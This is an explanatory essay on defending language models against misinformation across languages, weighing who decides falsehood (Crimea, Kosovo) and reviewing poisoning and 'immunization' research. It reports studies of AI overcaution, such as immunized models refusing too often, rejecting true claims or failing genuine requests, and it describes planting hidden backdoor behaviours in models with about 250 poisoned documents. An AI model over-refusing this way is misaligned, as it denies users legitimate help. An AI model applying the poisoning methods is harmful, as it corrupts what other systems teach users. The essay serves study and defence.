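# Who Defines Falsehood When AI Models Are Defended Against Misinformation Across Languages and Cultures

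## Why a defence against misinformation needs a definition of falsehood

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, learn from an enormous body of human text, some of which is wrong. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive; disinformation is the deliberate kind. Researchers and companies have proposed many defences to stop models from learning misinformation or repeating it to users. These defences treat some claims differently from others, so somebody has to decide which claims are false. This decision is easy for a debunked hoax but much harder for a claim that whole communities disagree about.

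Russia annexed Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula on the Black Sea, in 2014 and has controlled it since. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) reports that GPT-4, given the question "To which country does Crimea belong?", answered "Ukraine" when asked in Ukrainian and "Russia" when asked in Russian, though the Russian answer also noted the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. An English speaker might get either name, or a paragraph that gives both and picks neither. A defence against misinformation needs a definition of falsehood to determine which of these answers, if any, it should suppress.

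The word "belong" is part of the difficulty. "Russia" is correct if the word means day-to-day government, but on legal title, the United Nations General Assembly has affirmed the "territorial integrity of Ukraine" and described the Crimean referendum of March 2014 as "having no validity", as quoted in *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023). In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, Russian outlets present 96–97% support for "reunification", while Ukrainian outlets write of a "puppet government" in Crimea. Neither side shows signs of conceding. Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) cites a Ukrainian source close to the peace talks who said in November that Ukraine would never recognise Russia's control of the territories it occupies.

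Even researchers who only want to measure what models say have to take a position on this, and they have taken different ones. Li and his co-authors hold that disputed territories have no "ground-truth". They avoid the word "accuracy" and score answers by agreement with a table drawn from a Wikipedia article. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three current models how far they agreed with paired statements about the war in 112 languages, and calls each statement pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian to mark the direction of the argument, "not their factual status". Samokhodskyi, the founder of the organisation Policy Genome, went the other way. He tested six models on seven questions about what he calls well-documented facts of the war and graded the answers for accuracy and propaganda. By that standard DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda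 in 29% of its Russian answers and was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, as Euronews (2026) reported. (With seven questions, 29% would be two answers.)

Li and Chupilkin could leave open what is true because they set out to describe differences, but a defence eventually has to either keep a page or delete it. Keeping every page is also a choice, and it probably means that the model's answer in each language follows whatever people have written most often in that language.

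### Where a model's content comes from

Developers first pretrain a model on a vast quantity of text, much of it from the public web. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who writes online may contribute to it. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word or fragment that actually came next slightly more likely. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so a claim repeated on thousands of pages becomes a likely continuation even if it is false. Nobody can go back and remove a bad page from the finished model, because the model doesn't contain the pages themselves, only a single set of parameters that all of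 them have influenced.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers written by people or pairs of answers that human raters have ranked. Somebody does look at the content at this stage, so a developer who includes an example answer about Crimea has decided what a good answer about Crimea is.

The third route is retrieval, which means looking up documents when the model is asked a question and giving it both together. The documents can outweigh what the model learned earlier. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), the small model GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia's claim to Crimea when it answered unaided and Ukraine's claim when it received documents, most of which supported Ukraine. Whoever decides which documents a retrieval system may search therefore has a large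 influence on the answer.

### Data poisoning, and why a little text can matter

Data poisoning means placing text where a model will learn from it or retrieve it, in order to change what the model says. Poisoning and misinformation only partly overlap. A poisoner can plant a one-sided selection of true statements, and people who believe a rumour can fill the web with it without thinking about language models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories help a defender who is looking for an attacker, but not one assessing a page that somebody posted in good faith, which can only be judged by its content.

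In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, joint work with Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Davies and Gal (2025) report that as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and Anthropic puts the poisoned share of their training text at 0.00016%. Until recently, many researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model is a great deal of text.

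The hidden behaviour in this experiment was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. A nonsense phrase also has no competition in the training text, whereas 250 pages about Crimea would join a very large number of other pages about Crimea. Small amounts of text should matter most where little else exists. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) use the term "data voids" for obscure or breaking subjects on which a hostile group can easily become the leading source. A language with few pages online presumably has more of them.

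*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides a more direct test for false claims. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact reported that 183 people faced legal action of some kind, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a model on the false posts, corrected versions of the posts, or neutral text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. The copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The study covers only one family of claims and one model. The three training runs on false posts produced the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers,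 so the exact rate is unreliable, but the gap between false and neutral text is large.

The bushfire case also shows how precise a definition of falsehood has to be. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, and a check that searched for 183 would have missed them. A further experiment paired the correct figure, 24, with the false wording "arrests for arson", and the model then asserted arrests in 58.3% of its answers. So "183 is false" did not fully describe what was wrong with the posts. Somebody had to read the police statement, notice that it distinguished legal action from charges over deliberately lit fires, and decide that the distinction mattered.

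### Where a defence can act

Such a decision produces a label (false, true or unreliable) that a defence attaches to a claim, document or source. Ferentinos and her co-authors, who have worked on trust and safety at companies including Meta and Twitter, go through the tools available to developers, from data collection to the finished answer. The main ones are below, grouped by where they act.

| Point of action | What the defence does | Where the label comes from |
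|---|---|---|
| Documents, before pretraining | Removes pages or reduces their weight | Fact-checkers' verdicts, or automatic signs of poor quality |
| Sources, for training or retrieval | Blocks some outlets and favours others | A list of outlets that somebody has judged |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model to reject claims marked as false | Collections of fact-checked claims, or human raters |
| The finished answer | Compares it with a reference source, adds a warning or sends it to a reviewer | An encyclopedia, a fact-checking service or the reviewer |

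A reference source is the text or body that the defence accepts as correct when it assigns labels. Every row of the table depends on one, though this is less obvious in some cases, such as automatic filtering of documents, which can look purely technical. For example, Ferentinos and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of medical pages that rely heavily on journals with a low impact factor (a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal), and flagging topics discussed mainly on obscure websites. Such rules are attractive because no human has to read the page, but they measure a source's standing, so an accurate report in the little-read press of a small language community may fail them just as a planted story would.

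Labels on sources are coarser still. Blocking an outlet removes its football results along with its propaganda. Fine-tuning needs labels on individual claims. Model immunization trains a model on claims that fact-checkers have labelled false, each paired with a correction. The label is all that separates this method from an attack, and *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) says that "immunization becomes poison" without it.

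The need for a definition of falsehood is clearest when a defence checks a model's finished answers. FEVER, a widely used test of automatic fact-checking, compares claims with evidence from Wikipedia and marks each as Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Info. "Refuted" means that Wikipedia contradicts the claim. Calling the claim false also assumes that Wikipedia is right. Even calibration, in which developers train a model to state how confident it is, needs a definition of falsehood. Somebody must mark the model's answers right or wrong before developers can check whether it is right nine times out of ten when it claims 90% confidence.

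Defending a model only at the last point would let a developer judge a handful of answers instead of the whole web, but an answer can pass its check while the model still makes errors elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities in place of the true ones and then retrained them on the truth. When asked directly, the retrained models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But in a game that used their yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards, they were right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones without replacing them, which is closer to how the web usually looks. Defenders therefore have a reason to act at the earlier points, where they need labels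 for far more text and can examine each page far less closely.

### Whether a claim is false, and who may act on it

Labelling a claim as misinformation combines two judgments. The first is that the claim is false, which depends on evidence that may be decisive, thin or absent. The second is that a particular body is entitled to act against the claim by deleting the page, blocking the outlet or training the model to contradict the user. More evidence does not settle the second judgment, because it concerns authority, accountability and the consequences of mistakes.

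Knowing whether a claim is true is different from having the authority to decide what a model may say. The New South Wales police were well placed to know how many people they had charged, so their statement is a good reference for that number, but that doesn't mean they should decide what a model may say about the fires. A government may have the legal power to make a company remove a claim from its products, but the removal doesn't show whether the claim was true. Similarly, someone may be convinced that Ukraine's title to Crimea is sound and still object if a developer removes every Russian official statement from the training text, perhaps because a model trained without Russia's arguments cannot explain them to a student or answer them.

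Ferentinos and colleagues treat the decision to act as a matter of governance. They see the tools being used "once a policy has been established", and they acknowledge valid arguments for and against acting. Raza and colleagues would limit immunization to clearly discredited falsehoods on which there is broad consensus, and they ask for "additional human oversight" of contested claims. That limit is sensible, but somebody must still decide which claims are contested, and the choice of overseers may matter more than having them. For example, panels in Moscow and Kyiv would be unlikely to classify statements about Crimea the same way.

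How much authority a defence needs also depends on where it acts. A user who sees a warning beneath an answer can disagree with it, follow the citation and look elsewhere. But users cannot see the documents a developer removed before pretraining. If the developer relied on one language community's judgment, the removal may also change answers for people who write in another language and had no say in the decision.

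## Ways two communities can disagree about a claim

Two communities can give opposite verdicts on the same sentence for at least six reasons. One community may be wrong about a fact, or the two may mean different things by the same words or follow different institutions. In the last two cases, a labeller (the person or program that assigns the labels) who marks the sentence "false" may be labelling something other than a factual error. Many disputes, including the one over Crimea, have several of these causes at once.

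### Six kinds of disagreement

The easiest case is when a community rejects settled evidence. Radiometric dating, which relies on the steady decay of radioactive elements in rock, puts the age of the Earth at about 4.5 billion years. Young-earth creationists, who read the Book of Genesis as history, put it at several thousand. Millions of people sincerely believe this, but it is false. The sentence "Many creationists believe that the Earth is about 6,000 years old" is still true, because it only reports what they believe, and a filter that deleted it would remove accurate information about religion.

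Two communities sometimes disagree because the evidence doesn't settle the question. Estimates of how many people the atomic bomb had killed in Hiroshima by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to about 140,000. Nobody knows exactly how many people were in the city when the bomb fell, and the fire destroyed many of the records. There is a true number, but a labeller who marks either estimate as false is claiming to know more than the evidence allows. The labeller can still mark a total of 2,000 as false, because no reading of the evidence allows it, and can do the same for the statement that historians agree on an exact figure.

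The same words can also express different claims. In the question about Crimea, "belongs" can mean control or legal title, so two people can give opposite answers without contradicting each other, and neither answer can be called false until someone specifies the meaning. Translation makes this worse. A German *Billion* is a thousand times an English billion, so a label that is right for a sentence in one language can be wrong for its word-for-word counterpart in the other.

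Spelling out a claim's meaning doesn't settle the disagreement when the fact depends on recognition by institutions. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The United States and most members of the European Union recognise it as a state, while Serbia, Russia and China do not. "Kosovo is a member of the United Nations" is false, because the UN has a procedure for admitting members and has not admitted Kosovo. No comparable procedure decides whether Kosovo is a state, and international lawyers disagree about whether recognition creates a state or only acknowledges one. A labeller can safely label a wrong statement about who recognises Kosovo false, but not either side's answer on whether it is a state.

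Other claims are evaluative, such as "the bombing of Hiroshima was justified". Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, contrasts "Rembrandt was born in 1606", which anyone can check regardless of their attitudes, with "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens", which is a matter of opinion. Historical records can't settle whether the bombing was justified, but a fact-checker can examine the reasons people give. If someone argues that it was unjustified because Japan had already offered to surrender unconditionally, the fact-checker can say that Japan had made no such offer. That reason is false, though the judgment may still rest on others.

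Finally, an article can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Imagine a short article saying that Crimea was part of Soviet Russia until 1954, that most of its people speak Russian, and that the official result of the 2014 referendum was 97% for joining Russia. It leaves out that Russian troops controlled the peninsula by the time of the vote, and that 54% of Crimean voters had backed Ukrainian independence in 1991. The article invites the false conclusion that Crimeans had always wanted to leave Ukraine. To label it misleading, someone has to say what a fair account would have included, which is much harder than checking a number. A Ukrainian article could mislead in the same way by leaving out the Russian-speaking majority.

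### Truth as independent of communities

On the everyday view of truth, the number of people who believe a claim has no bearing on whether it is true, and for many facts this is plainly right. Searle offers a test that he calls rough: could the fact have existed if there had never been any conscious beings? The age of the Earth passes this test, while the death toll at Hiroshima fails it, but only because the dead were conscious beings. Later opinion still cannot change the number.

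A labeller who holds this view weighs the evidence, ignores opinion polls and needs at least three labels: true, false and unknown. The age of the Earth is the same for every community, but labellers belong to communities too and may mistake their own community's reading of the evidence for the truth, which is a good reason to check their work.

### Relativism and contextualism

Relativism about truth is the view that one answer need not hold for everybody. MacFarlane (2005) makes this precise in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*. In an ordinary theory, whether a sentence is true depends on its context of use, which covers who said it, when and where. MacFarlane adds a context of assessment, the situation of whoever is judging the sentence. A sentence is assessment-sensitive if its truth varies with the context of assessment while the context of use stays fixed. Relativism is the view that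 at least one such sentence exists.

Contextualism is a more modest view, on which truth depends on the speaker's standards, not the judge's. Matters of taste show the difference most easily. In an example from *Relativism* (2011), Joe says "This vegemite sandwich is tasty", and Sasha, who dislikes vegemite, rejects what he says.

| Position | Whose standard of taste counts | Verdict on Joe's remark | What a labeller would do |
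|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | The one correct standard | The same for Joe and Sasha | Store one label for everybody |
| Contextualism | The speaker's | True, whoever judges it | Find out what the speaker meant, then store one label |
| Relativism | The judge's | True as judged by Joe, false as judged by Sasha | Store a separate label for each group of readers |

Contextualism doesn't easily explain why Sasha objects, since she presumably knows that Joe likes the sandwich. Under relativism, the two can really disagree without either being mistaken. Philosophers call this "faultless disagreement", and Marconi describes it as a sense in which both sides may be right.

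Contextualism suits sentences like "Crimea belongs to Russia", where the labeller can ask which sense of "belongs" the speaker meant. MacFarlane's relativism supports separate labels for different communities on very few claims, although separate labels may be attractive for a model with users in many countries, because no community would have to accept another's. He thinks there is a good case for relativism about sentences concerning the future, what "might" be so, who knows what, and personal taste. *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge* (Wright, 2016) points out that this kind of relativism can apply to some subjects and not others, and that MacFarlane, unlike the ancient Greek philosopher Protagoras, makes no general claim about truth. When people say that a claim is "true for" a community, they may mean only that the community believes it. MacFarlane's theory does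 not imply that the Earth is 6,000 years old for creationists.

"Might" is the item on MacFarlane's list that matters most to a defence against misinformation. Suppose a news page from the first day after an earthquake says "Survivors might still be under the rubble", and a week later rescuers have searched everywhere. A contextualist calls the sentence true, judging it by what the reporter knew that day, while a relativist calls it false, judging it by what is known now. Both would probably be satisfied if the labeller kept the date with the page.

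MacFarlane tests for relativism by looking at when people withdraw what they have said. On his view, a speaker who asserts something commits to withdrawing it later if it is untrue by the standards that apply then. So if Joe says vegemite is tasty and later comes to hate it, he should take back his remark, whereas a contextualist would let him stand by it. Marques argues in *Relative Correctness* that nobody can make sense of such a practice, so the theory is disputed even for claims about taste.

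MacFarlane does not ask speakers to withdraw whatever is untrue by a challenger's standards. If they did withdraw it, their remaining assertions would reflect nobody's point of view, like a bush pruned by several gardeners with different tastes. A cautious developer who deleted every page that any community considers false would have the same problem. Few pages about Crimea would remain, and they would satisfy neither Russians nor Ukrainians.

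Disagreement alone does not prove relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two siblings who remember the piano in their childhood home as standing in different rooms. At least one of them has misremembered, and nobody concludes that the piano's position was relative. Anyone who argues for relativism from a disagreement must also show that neither side made a mistake.

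### Facts that institutions create

Searle thinks that even money and borders, which exist only because people accept them, don't support relativism. He says that institutional facts have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States. If everybody stopped accepting such bills, they would no longer be money. Yet a person who denies that the paper is a twenty-dollar bill is mistaken, because the fact depends on what people collectively accept and not on one person's opinion.

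Searle's story about borders begins with a wall around a village. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, and the line still works as a border only because the villagers accept that they may not cross it. The story has only one community. If the people across the valley never accepted the line, "X counts as Y" (here, "the stones count as a border") may hold in the village's context but not in theirs.

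A labeller who follows Searle can handle this by stating the context in the claim. "Under Russian law, Crimea is part of Russia" and "Under Ukrainian law, Crimea is part of Ukraine" are both true, and anyone can check them. Kagan similarly argues in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that even if what people are morally permitted to do depends on their society's code, there can be an objective answer about what a given person is permitted to do.

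Adding the context to a claim doesn't settle which context should count when a map has to show a single border. An institutional status such as ownership can hold in one setting and fail in another. Searle discusses countries such as Egypt, where many families occupy land without title deeds. Their neighbours accept them as owners, but they cannot use the land as collateral for a loan because banks require a document. Similarly, someone with Russian papers for a house in Crimea might be accepted as its owner locally but not by a foreign court.

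A community can also accept an institution's general rule and then misapply it, so acceptance leaves room for error. As a member of the United Nations, Russia has accepted the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force against another state's territorial integrity. A lawyer can therefore argue that "The Charter permitted the annexation" is false, even if many Russian newspapers print it. The argument depends on what the Charter says and what Russian troops did.

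### Moral disagreement

People have been most tempted to conclude from disagreement that there is "no fact of the matter" when the disagreement is about ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad".

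The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a more careful argument in his book *Ethics* (1977). He accepted that historians and biologists also disagree, and that there are still facts in their subjects. But he thought people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because they live that way, and not the other way round. He concluded that moral disagreement is better explained by moral codes that "reflect ways of life" (quoted in Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity*) than by some societies perceiving objective values badly.

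The argument from moral disagreement is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the case against rival explanations. Realists, who hold that moral claims can be objectively true, offer several. Two societies may share a basic principle but apply it in different conditions, or they may share values but disagree about the facts. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) criticises the attempt to explain away moral disagreements by saying that the parties agree about values. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, reviews the various arguments from disagreement and finds that some clearly fail, while others pose a challenge that realism may well be able to meet.

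Even if Mackie is right, relativism does not follow. He held an error theory, as the title of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* indicates. On this theory, moral judgments are meant to describe objective values, but there are none. A labeller who applied it literally would mark both "the war was just" and "the war was unjust" as false, which would be useless as a filter. For a realist labeller, one of the two sentences may be true, but a fact-checker has no special skill at finding out which.

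Knowing why people disagree is still useful in practice. Two communities may judge a war differently because they hold different beliefs about who fired first, in which case accurate reporting could bring their judgments closer. But if they would disagree even with the same beliefs about the fighting, developers whose defence marks one judgment as false are taking a moral position and should admit it.

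### When both sides seem equally well placed

A labeller who thinks a question has a true answer must still decide how much weight to give another community's disagreement. Philosophers study a simplified version of this problem, asking what two epistemic peers should do when they reach different conclusions. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence equally well and are equally good at judging it.

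Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Christensen thinks the first friend should lower his confidence in $43 until he considers the two answers about equally likely. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the equal weight view and applies it to the harder question of whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s, when both parties have studied the same statistics. Elga argues that if you could favour your own answer every time, you could come to believe you were the better judge merely by counting your disagreements and assuming your friend had made most of the errors.

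Christensen uses a case about two doctors to argue against the view that both sides can be reasonable and should leave each other alone. The doctors weigh the same evidence differently, and one gives theory A a 65% chance of explaining a patient's symptoms while the other gives it 35%. The first doctor cannot comfortably tell the second that 35% is just as well supported and then order the excruciating treatment for A based on the 65% estimate. A developer who deletes pages based on one community's reading, while conceding that another reading is equally well supported, is in much the same position.

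The equal weight view seems to require suspending judgment on nearly all political questions, since capable people disagree about most of them. Elga calls this problem "spinelessness". He replies that people rarely count their opponents on such questions as peers, because they also disagree about many connected questions and so have little common ground for judging who is reliable. This describes Russian and Ukrainian readers well. They disagree about legal title, about who did what in 2014 and about which newspapers to trust, so unlike the friends in the restaurant, they have no agreed track record.

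Kelly (2010) argues in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* that the equal weight view gives the original evidence too little weight. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% and 90%, but both have misread data that support only 30%. Splitting the difference, as the equal weight view recommends, gives 85%, and it would be odd if their meeting had made that figure reasonable. On Kelly's total evidence view, the right response depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. Someone who judged the evidence correctly can therefore sometimes be right to stand firm. However, people who have misread the evidence usually feel just as sure that they read it correctly.

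The debate remains open. *More Hope for Conciliationism* reports that the view that people should move towards their peers' opinions has had a largely negative reception, while Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that the moderate versions of the two positions converge. How a labeller can respond to a disagreement depends partly on access to evidence. A labeller who cannot read Ukrainian or Russian has little choice but to weigh each side's conclusions, while one who has read the documents can also weigh the evidence in them.

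Both camps agree that the problem changes when the parties are not equally well placed to judge the claim. Kelly (2006) notes that disagreement need not be troubling if the other side lacks evidence or has not thought carefully. Christensen gives the example of clearly remembering that he had bacon and eggs for breakfast while a friend thinks he probably had cereal. He would not defer to the friend, or to a parent who is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school. The better-placed side may well be the smaller community, since people who live where something happened often know things that never reach the foreign press.

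Elga also has a rule for when you trust an adviser's judgment but know something she doesn't. You should believe what she would believe if she had your information. If your extra information is X, your probability for a claim H should be P′(H | X), her probability for H given X. In the case of the Australian bushfires, a labeller following this rule would ask what careful readers of the arson posts would have concluded if they had also seen the police statement, and would give much less weight to the opinion they formed without it.

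### Independent reports and copies

The number of reports also matters, but only when they are independent. Elga mentions that applying the equal weight view to many peers requires considering how independently they reached their conclusions.

Suppose that a claim starts with odds of 1 to 100, which means that it is 100 times as likely to be false as true. A newspaper then reports it, and such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

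new odds = old odds × 3

The odds are now 3 to 100, a probability of about 3%. If ten newspapers investigate separately and each report has the same strength, the multiplier is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The odds become about 590 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.8%. But if nine of the newspapers copied the tenth, the multiplier is still 3 and the probability about 3%. Once the first report existed, the copies would have appeared whether or not the claim was true.

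Two reports are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning of one doesn't change how likely the other is. Sources with different owners, cities or languages are not necessarily independent. *Belief dependence* (2019) proposes a related test based on whether an observer should have expected the sources to agree before hearing from them. If the observer could be sure beforehand that twenty people would agree, their agreement counts for no more than a single opinion.

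Even a multiplier of 3 can be too high. If a government would have issued the same script whether or not the claim was true, the script is equally likely either way, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same even if a thousand newspapers print it. Many real cases fall in between. If ten articles, or ten language editions of Wikipedia, trace back to two reporters who investigated separately, the multiplier is 9 and the claim's probability rises to about 8%.

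## Training a model on labelled falsehoods

Model immunization is named after vaccination. Raza and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and have since expanded their experiments. They expect that training a model on a small set of labelled falsehoods will help it resist similar ones. Most earlier attempts to make models truthful trained them only on correct answers. Immunization also shows the model which claims are wrong, so someone has to compile a list of false claims.

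### How the method works

One of the paper's examples is the claim that drinking bleach is good for you. A developer would first find the claim in a database of hoaxes, and a fact-checker would confirm that it is false. The developer would then quarantine it, keeping it apart from the ordinary training text so that the model is never trained on it without its label. Somebody would write a correction, for example that bleach is poisonous and can cause severe injury or death. The developer would mix many such pairs of claims and corrections into a much larger body of truthful material, fine-tune the model on the mixture and test it on false claims it was not trained on.

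Raza and colleagues recommend that the pairs make up 5 to 10% of the tokens (the words and fragments of words in the training material). They keep the share small because a model trained on too many falsehoods may start rejecting true statements that resemble them. They also recommend "booster shots" when new hoaxes appear, similar to yearly flu vaccine updates. They ask who would watch for those hoaxes and supply the updates, and suggest a dedicated team.

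No list can contain every false claim, so the method has to teach something more general. Raza and colleagues think models pick up the linguistic patterns that make falsehoods persuasive, such as hedging ("some doctors suspect"), false presuppositions ("Why did the government hide the cure?", which assumes there is one) and fabricated citations. A citation to a study that doesn't exist is false in itself, but careful writers also hedge when they report a real dispute.

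Style is an unreliable guide to truth. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used a model to rewrite 191,817 claims in five styles without changing what they assert. One claim, that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, is just as true in the sensational version, which begins "Blasting onto the music scene". False claims can also be soberly worded. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a study in which models accepted medical fabrications, especially when the wording was authoritative and clinical. The models were less vulnerable when the claims were framed with most kinds of logical fallacy. A model that learned to treat only evasive or excited writing as suspect would miss falsehoods written in authoritative, clinical language.

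### The experiments

In their latest experiments, Raza and colleagues trained four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,611 false claims with corrections and 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs. The false claims made up 5% of the examples. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and on 200 false claims held back from training.

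| Average over the four models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 40.1% | 52.5% |
| Held-back false claims rejected | 45.8% | 76.0% |

With 200 claims, chance could move one model's score by six or seven points in either direction, so a gain of 30 points is a real change in behaviour. The change also extended to subjects outside the training. After training on health claims alone, models rejected 84.2% of false health claims and 65.2% of false claims on other subjects, compared with an average of 45.8% before training.

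Raza and colleagues report that the models kept their general ability. In an earlier pilot with one small model, accuracy on ordinary questions slipped only from 85% to 84%, while truthful responses to misleading questions rose from 60% to 78%. (The pilot's write-up calls this a gain of nearly 30% "absolute", but the absolute gain is 18 points.)

The health result may mean that the models learned something general about falsehoods, such as how they are worded or where their reasoning fails. Or it may mean that the models learned to contradict most claims. The rejection test cannot distinguish between these explanations because all 200 of its claims were false.

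### True claims and contested ones

A model that rejected every statement would have scored 100% on that test. Suppose users bring a model 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. If training raised its rejection rate for false claims from 45.8% to 76.0%, it would catch about 60 more falsehoods. If the same training also made it reject another 10% of the 800 true claims, it would contradict 80 more users who were right.

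TruthfulQA is only a partial check on this, since many of its questions are built around a misconception and a habit of contradicting also helps on those. Accuracy on ordinary questions is more reassuring, but answering a question is a different task from judging someone else's claim. Raza and colleagues also noticed that many of the immunized pilot model's remaining errors were overly cautious refusals.

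Adding true statements to the test would be easy. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) takes multiple-choice questions that professionals have translated into many languages and turns each into three false statements and one true one. Its sample has 2,685 false and 895 true statements. Researchers would have to score the two groups separately, because a model that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. They would also need a rule for what counts as rejection, since models often respond ambiguously to factual errors.

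*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which cites the immunization work, reports a related experiment that did measure both kinds of error. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 249 false notices, such as fake payment requests, paired with refusals, and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. In half of the tests, they first asked the model to rate how credible the notice was.

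| Model | Credibility question first? | Acted on an attack, before → after | Carried out a genuine request, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama | No | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma | Yes | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |
| Gemma | No | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

When the credibility question came first, Gemma failed about one in six genuine requests after training, compared with one in 40 before. A test containing only attacks would have missed these failures and ranked Gemma's result above Llama's. Both models were less protected without the credibility question, and Llama's remaining improvement varied widely between training runs. Similarly, testing an immunized model by asking it to judge a claim may make it look more resistant than it would be if a user mentioned the claim in passing.

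*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) also uses the vaccine metaphor, but puts the "inoculation" in the prompt instead of training the model. The prompt warns the model that a text may hide malicious intent and supplies an analysis of that intent. Prompts of this kind also have drawbacks. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash about misleading content, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but legitimate actions fell from 89% to 48%. Even an unrelated message lowered one Gemma model's credibility ratings, and did so more for genuine information than for the generated stories.

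The notices in *Beyond Belief* concern fictional organisations, so the researchers could decide which ones were false. Nobody can do that with contested claims, and neither experiment included any. A fuller test would include claims that a model should neither accept nor reject, such as the high and low estimates of the death toll at Hiroshima.

Some models may already lean towards rejecting claims on sensitive subjects. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 refused requests for supportive and critical fact-checking passages at very different rates. For instance, the model declined to write a passage supporting claims about Donald Trump. The researchers suspect that this imbalance gives automated fact-checking a negative bias on controversial topics. Training that rewards only rejection could make such a bias worse.

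### When a label is wrong

Standard fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the following quantity for each pair of a claim and its correction:

loss = −log P(correction | claim)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the correction after reading the claim, so the loss shrinks as the correction becomes more likely. The formula does not depend on whether the correction is true. If somebody mistakenly labels a true claim as false, training teaches the model to deny it, just as it teaches the model to deny that bleach is healthy.

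Reputable sources make such mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on Twitter that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne" and labelled the statement a fact. It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A developer collecting health misinformation that spring could reasonably have relied on the WHO, the most obvious reference source, and paired "The virus is airborne" with a denial.

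Wrong labels can affect how a model judges claims other than the mislabelled ones. De Lima and his co-authors wanted models that were slightly too ready to believe claims written in a particular style, such as an emotional one. They first tried relabelling the false claims in that style as supported. The model then called far too many claims supported and became much worse at the task overall, so they gave up the approach. Marking true claims as false would presumably make a model reject more claims, though they did not test that.

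Labels can also be wrong because nobody has read the material. Kanaan and colleagues had four models write stories meant to mislead, and used one of the four to select the credible ones. Two annotators then read 150 of the selected stories and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The researchers therefore wrote a separate set of false notices for their main experiment. A developer who labelled the whole collection false without reading it would mostly have trained a model to contradict true statements. Even the annotators often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable.

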